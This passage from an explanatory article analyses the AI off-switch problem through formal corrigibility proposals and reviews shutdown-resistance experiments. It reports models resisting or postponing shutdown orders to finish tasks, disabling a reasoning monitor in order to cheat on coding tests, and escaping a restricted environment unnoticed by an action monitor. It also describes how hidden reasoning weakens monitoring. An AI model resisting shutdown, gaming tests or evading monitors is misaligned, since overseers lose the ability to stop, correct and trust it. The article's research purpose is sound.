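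U₁ rewards the AI for asking, but the rules of the game make it obey. The human's answer takes effect automatically, so the AI cannot ask and then ignore the reply.

The design is more useful as a specification of what an AI would have to learn. It is easy to tell whether the AI waited in a game with three moves, but in real software the training signal has to identify which of countless actions bypass the human, which statements are true and which side effects matter. Nayebi describes this as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating each objective accurately, and proves a bound on the damage from errors.

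The bound assumes that the AI's estimate of its total score is never wrong by more than e. With the weights above and perfect planning, the chance that the AI fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most 28e/3. If e is 0.01, this limit is about 9 per cent. Once e exceeds about 0.11, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Larger weights widen the margins, but they also magnify any error in the objectives they multiply. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every case, including rare ones that barely affect an average.

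A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to any new agents that the AI creates. Its proof needs every safety margin to exceed anything the AI could gain or lose in later rounds, which restricts how much the AI can care about the future. The margin for impact is always less than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make the largest possible score in one round more than 4.5α₄. If γ is the discount factor, the proof therefore requires

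α₄ > 9α₄ × γ/(1 − γ)

so γ must be below 1/10. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3, but that calculation raises α₄ without raising the weights that have to stay above it. For more patient AIs, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. At a discount factor of 1/10, a payoff two rounds away counts for 1 per cent of its value, so without such a cap the theorem covers only AIs that hardly plan ahead.

Even perfect deference doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi proves that deference and benefit to the human are logically independent, using two simple games:

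- Acting is always worth −2, not acting is worth −1, and the human always says yes. A fully deferential AI asks, and the payoff is −2.
- Acting is always worth a small positive amount and not acting is worth 0. An AI that disables the switch and acts benefits the human without deferring to her.

The optimal plan in the File Deletion Game is a less artificial example of the second kind. Nayebi adds that the design's expected payoff is at least zero under Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions. This is a weak guarantee, since always asking in the File Deletion Game meets it but has a lower expected payoff than the best plan.

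### Ranking the shutdown order first

Nayebi calls these objectives lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The AI actually maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, which behaves this way only because each objective has a known limit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows what can happen without such a limit.

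Suppose an AI gets 25 points for complying with a shutdown order and could earn up to 10 points for each remaining task. With two tasks left, it complies. With three, it can earn 30 points by blocking the shutdown. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make blocking the better choice. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 10, so the AI would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

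Benavoli and colleagues propose that the AI compare options by obedience first and use the value of the tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of gains in task value can add up to a gain in obedience. The obedience ranking has to depend on the human's order. After an order to shut down, being off ranks higher, and otherwise staying on does. They argue that an AI would have trouble learning this ranking from people's choices. If the data don't record which order was in force, the AI learns only whether people preferred it on or off more often, and may block or cause shutdowns accordingly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the obedience ranking and having the AI learn only the value of the tasks.

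A strict ranking becomes awkward when outcomes are uncertain. In their example, a robot whose highest rule is not to kill might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, since any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the order is clear and designers can prepare for it, much as a pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot. But the same difficulty returns if an AI thinks a useful task might slightly reduce the chance of a future shutdown order getting through, because under a strict ranking no amount of useful work could justify that risk.

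The ranking also applies to orders, not to asking for permission. In the File Deletion Game, nobody has ordered a shutdown when the AI sees legacy code, so an AI with this ranking could still run the code without asking.

The same paper also drops the assumption that the human can always say which of two options she prefers. In training, people usually have to pick one of two answers even if each is better in a different way. A rational person forced to choose may pick differently on different days, so she looks like a noisy human, and an AI that is certain of a noisy human's preferences never defers to her. If she can answer that neither option is better, a weaker form of the 2017 result holds, in which no choice is better than deferring to a rational human. But the model leaves the AI undecided when the options really are incomparable, and it doesn't help with the File Deletion Game, where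 the human knows what she wants and lacks only a fact about the code.

### A full report with every question

The human in that game lacks a fact, so the most direct remedy is to have the AI tell her. With just a one-bit report on the code, an AI that always waits achieves a payoff of 2, compared with 7/4 for the bypass plan.

If sending a report doesn't itself lower the payoff and the human understands it, waiting with a full report never does worse than bypassing her. In the five rows of the table at the start, always waiting with a full report gives payoffs of 2, 1, 5/3, 5/3 and 11/6, each at least as high as the best payoff without messages. Always deferring without a report therefore never loses more than the report would add. In the File Deletion Game, it loses 3/4 and the report would add 1.

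This design restores the assumption that Garber and colleagues dropped, that the human knows everything the AI knows. Of these proposals, only this one both has the AI ask every time and recovers all of the lost payoff. Its weakness is that each question and its report take up some of the human's limited attention. If that lowers the payoff by k each time, always reporting earns 2 − k. The bypass plan asks only half the time and earns 7/4 − k/2, which is better when k is above 1/2.

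The reports have to be complete as well as true. Under Nayebi's design, an empty message counts as truthful, and only the fifth objective gives the AI a reason to add anything useful. The fourth could outweigh it if the impact measures count the effects of actions the human approves. With the weights above, the AI could then lose 11 points from her approval and gain at most 5 in usefulness over an outcome worth 0, so it would prefer whichever true message made her most likely to refuse. Designers could avoid this by counting only effects she hasn't approved.

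### Accepting a shutdown without asking first

Two other proposals don't require the AI to share the human's payoff, so they are relevant when the AI's goal may be wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that the AI accepts being shut down or having its goal changed.

The first step is to let the AI refuse a shutdown signal without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. The second step is to reward each action by its expected value under the original goal, assuming the AI would refuse any signal, plus a small bonus for accepting a shutdown signal. The AI receives this reward when it chooses the action, and later rewards don't count.

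Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target worth 10, with a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown signal on the way, or first press a button that blocks the signal, which costs it 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse the signal | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight, accept the signal | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
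| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now walks straight to the target and shuts down if it gets the signal. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the change does not reduce the robot's performance until a signal arrives.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that the models could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if they showed an intention to cheat. When the instructions set the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that a model could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the instructions set the modified goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, because the modification does not correct the flaws in the original goal.

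Under this method, the AI acts as it would under the original goal until a signal arrives, so an AI that began with the shared payoff could still run legacy code without asking permission. Hudson also notes that an AI may do serious harm before anyone can send a signal, and that the method doesn't strictly discourage ways of blocking signals that have no downside for the AI.

Thornley's 2025 proposal, POST-agency, gives the AI preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens while the agent is running. Suppose an agent can pay one coin to make an early shutdown less likely. If it pays, it will have one coin fewer whether its run is short or long. Because it never compares a short run with a long one, a better chance of a long run doesn't make up for the lost coin, so the agent doesn't pay.

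Hudson objects that this approach can reduce performance and that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain. It might therefore prepare for a long run that will almost never happen. The approach's effect on the File Deletion Game depends on what "off" means. If switching off only cancels one proposal, every outcome has the same length, and the AI still has the same reason to run legacy code unasked.

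### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* assumes that an AI shouldn't ask about everything. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a control layer decides whether to go ahead or ask the human. At the same time, the human decides whether to trust the AI or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and she is overseeing.

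The main theorem shows that, under two conditions, if the AI benefits from switching from asking to acting at some step, the switch doesn't make the human worse off. The first condition is that the players' incentives are linked through a common function, so that whenever either player gains by changing their own behaviour, the function rises by the same amount. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from the AI asking. Both conditions hold if the players have the same payoff, but then the theorem is obvious. Running legacy code without asking in the File Deletion Game is consistent with the theorem, because both the AI and the human gain. The theorem therefore guarantees that an AI acting without asking doesn't harm the human by her own measure, but not that she keeps control.

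In the experiments, the players shared a reward that heavily penalised unsafe actions and slightly penalised questions and oversight. One test used language models as both players and simulated office and household errands, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw at similar rates.

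This is a much better use of attention than asking every time, but the designers must first specify which actions are unsafe. In the model, both players also see the full state of the task, so neither has the private information that causes the trouble in the File Deletion Game. No one has tested whether a person with less information than the AI could learn to oversee it at the right moments.

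## What shutdown tests on language models can and cannot confirm

The results about deference are mathematical, so no experiment on a language model could refute them, but an experiment could show whether real systems behave like the AI in the game. Several groups have tested whether language models obey shutdown orders, and some models carry on after being told to stop. But these tests begin when the order arrives, whereas the off-switch game is about whether the AI lets the human decide whether to shut it down.

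### Maths problems interrupted by a shutdown

The best-known test comes from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

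The shutdown in this test doesn't depend on whether the answers are still worth having, so it resembles the switch that lightning presses. In the 2017 game, an AI that wants the task done should disable such a switch. The high rates are therefore consistent with the theory, but also with almost any explanation in which the model is trying to finish its task.

Instructions strongly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

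Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediately triggering the shutdown as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs without a warning, and in 84 per cent when told in advance to allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even after learning that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the order came after it had submitted its answers.

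The investigators concluded that the model was unsure which of two instructions to follow, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. A reader replied that the model may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and simply given explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators answered that, to avoid shutdown, a model needs only to recognise that it would stop the current task. The experiment can't settle how far such reasoning would spread to other tasks, but both sides agree that the unfinished task matters. In the game's terms, the clearer instruction gives the model information about what the user wants but doesn't change what either player knows about the maths.

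### Shutdown orders in the middle of real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test newer models on a wider range of tasks. They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a shutdown request and record what a model does next. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from the software benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of recorded conversations with developers. With seven models, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 trials. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

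Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three. Grok 4.6, a successor to the most resistant model in the maths test, never exceeded 0.4 per cent, although the two tests differ too much for this to show progress.

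The signature check makes this test more relevant to the game, because an order is informative only if it comes from the right person. Suppose continuing gains 1 if a request is fake and loses 9 if it is genuine, while stopping is worth 0. An AI that shares the operator's payoff should continue only if it believes the chance that the request is genuine is below 10 per cent. If checking the signature takes almost no effort, the AI should check it whenever the result might change its decision.

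In an earlier set of trials, the shutdown requests arrived as plain text, with no named operator and no signature to check. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was 47.5 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Fable 5, compared with 11.7 and 0 per cent in the main trials. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response was to ignore them and continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

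Fable 5 behaved as one would expect of an AI that cares who wants it to stop. Qwen's behavior is harder to explain that way. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen produced most of the responses that called a genuine request suspicious, and few of those responses used the check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. The comparison is confounded, though, because the main trials also added instructions about the shutdown procedure.

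Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In some responses, the model put the task first. Kimi K3 received a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop at once, but treated it as a reason to work faster. In another trial, it verified a shutdown request but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

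That last reply could be useful to an operator who didn't know the fix was ready. If she could read it and then repeat or withdraw her order, the exchange would look like an AI reporting what it knows and leaving the decision to her. In the test, nobody answers, and the reply counts as non-compliance. Responses that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing also count as non-compliance, and they make up 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses.

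Here is how the tests compare with the partially observable game:

| | The game | Maths tests | Biyani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI share the human's payoff? | yes, by definition | unknown; the prompt sets a task | unknown; the prompt sets a task |
| Does the AI have private information? | yes | none that the test depends on | perhaps, about the state of the work |
| Does the human know the AI's policy? | yes, in an optimal pair | no human takes part | no human takes part |
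| Is there a channel between them? | a question, sometimes messages | orders to the model only | the model can reply, but only the signature check gets an answer |
| What do the experimenters vary? | – | the wording and timing of the order | the task, the wording and timing of the order, and the signature check |

None of these tests varies what the human knows about the consequences of continuing, or what the AI knows and she doesn't, so they can't show whether private information makes a model defer less.

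An unfinished task and unclear instructions together explain most of the maths results, and an unfinished task explains part of the later ones. Training probably accounts for much of the difference between models that received the same requests, but neither study tested this by changing a model's training. The studies also don't test whether a model tries to prevent a shutdown order from being sent. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would score as fully compliant.

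A model may also behave differently if it identifies the situation as a possible test. In the maths test without a warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs. With a warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but the share rose to 89 per cent. The SWE-chat trials are more realistic. Two language models used as judges rated how much each transcript looked like a test, and the SWE-chat trials averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The benchmark trials scored 0.95 and 0.98.

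### How much of a model's reasoning people can see

There is better evidence that models can have information their overseers lack. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

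One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

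A model's actions can also be hard to follow. In one simulation, models tried to escape a restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Where the protection was weakest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

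In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without written steps. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Players in the game know everything that follows from what they observe, so a human given the same maths problem as the AI would already know the answer, and the AI's unwritten reasoning wouldn't count as private information. Real people don't see every consequence, so for them a conclusion that a model reaches silently works much like an observation that only the AI has made. Written reasoning lets the human see that conclusion. Losing written reasoning can't raise the best expected payoff, but it could make an ideal AI ask either more or less often. The institute's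 findings make the game's main assumption more realistic, but they don't show that any model has bypassed a human because of what it knew.

### Studies that come closer to the game

Other researchers have built settings in which one side knows something the other needs. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft. The assistant and the human share a reward, but only the human can see the house plan, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. With a simulated human, the assistant did 27 per cent of the building and cut the human's moves from about 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players.

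The assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, saw the human remove a block, and removed the rest of the extra blocks itself. The AI in the 2017 game is likewise expected to treat a human's intervention as evidence about what she wants. But the assistant has no off switch and can't ask for approval. It also knows nothing about the house that the human doesn't, so even with an off switch, the setting would differ from the one that produces the reversals, where each side knows something the other doesn't.

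Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest how ordinary training might lead a model to ask too few questions. Developers often train chatbots to produce single replies that people rate highly, which gives the model little incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants or ask for clarification. A model might therefore fail to consult its user because of its training, without comparing what it knows with what the user knows.

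Two recent studies look directly at asking. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, without being told the deadline. It can search documents, do other work, or ask a scripted human whose attention is limited. The experimenters compare several rules for when to ask, including always asking, so a rule rather than the model determines when the agent asks.

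*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) leaves more to the agent, which must work out which missing facts matter and ask an "operator" for them. A solver calculates how much each fact could change the best decision, and a comparison with complete information helps separate a failure to ask from a failure to plan. An experiment on the off-switch game could use both tools, although the operator in this paper supplies facts and doesn't decide whether the agent may act.

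*The Oversight Game* is the closest in structure, with a shared reward and a choice between acting and asking. Besides the office and household errands, it includes a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid where lava has appeared since its training. The human can recognise danger but doesn't know the way to the goal, so she can only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. After further training, the agent never entered the lava, and both players' intervention rates had fallen from about 50 to 28 per cent. The human's knowledge never changes, so the simulation can't show how the agent would respond if she knew more or less.

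### An experiment that varies who knows what

Testing the theory requires an experiment that changes one side's knowledge or the number of messages while keeping everything else fixed. The small games used to prove the propositions on information and messages already give exact predictions. In the last three rows of this table, the AI's most common observation occurs half the time.

| What changes | Setting | How often an ideal AI asks |
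|---|---|---|
| What the human knows (three versions) | first digit of the version | 100% |
| | full version number | 50% |
| | full version number and code type | 100% |
| What the AI knows (bug fixing) | nothing | 100% |
| | few bugs, or more than a few | 33% |
| | few, some or many bugs | 67% |
| How many messages the AI can choose from | one | 100% |
| | two | 50% |
| | three | 100% |

The game with three versions is the best one to test first. In it, running code A without asking lowers the expected payoff by 1/6 when the human sees only the first digit, and asking about code A lowers it by the same amount when she sees the full number. In the game with messages, the corresponding mistakes lower a payoff of nearly 10 by only 1/8, so a model might make them without much effect on its reward.

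The prediction about code A is also easy to distinguish from simpler habits. An ideal AI would stop asking about code A entirely once the human could see the full number, then start again once she could also see the code type. A model that always seeks permission would ask in all three settings, and one that never does would ask in none. A model that followed the rule "ask more when the human knows more" would ask at least as often once she could see the full number.

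The experimenters could also cut the harm code A does on version 1.1 from 2 to 0.5. The human's better view should then make no difference. Changing the story and the labels would help rule out the possibility that the model had simply read about the example.

A script could play the human at first, since her best answers in these settings don't depend on whether she infers anything from the AI's question. This would also avoid a problem with training both players together, which is that they can settle into a pattern where the human refuses everything and the AI never asks. They then earn 1/2, and neither can improve the result alone. The AI would look like it was bypassing the human for good reasons, when the two had only failed to find a better plan.

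Training both players would still be worthwhile, because the theory also predicts the order in which their strategies change. Suppose they start with the best plan for a human who sees only the first digit of the version number, in which the AI always asks, she approves only on version 2.0, and they earn 1. Once she sees the full number, she can raise this to 7/6 by also approving on version 1.1. The AI can then raise it to 4/3 by running code A without asking. If these changes occurred in this order during training, the experimenters would have good evidence that her better information had caused the drop in deference.

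Giving a model the payoffs in a prompt would be easier than training it, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves in its ordinary work. A model could work out the best plan when prompted and still ask the human every time in practice, or it could fail to work out the plan but follow it anyway. The experiment therefore needs a version in which the model uses real tools, is rewarded for the outcome, and gets no instructions about when to ask.
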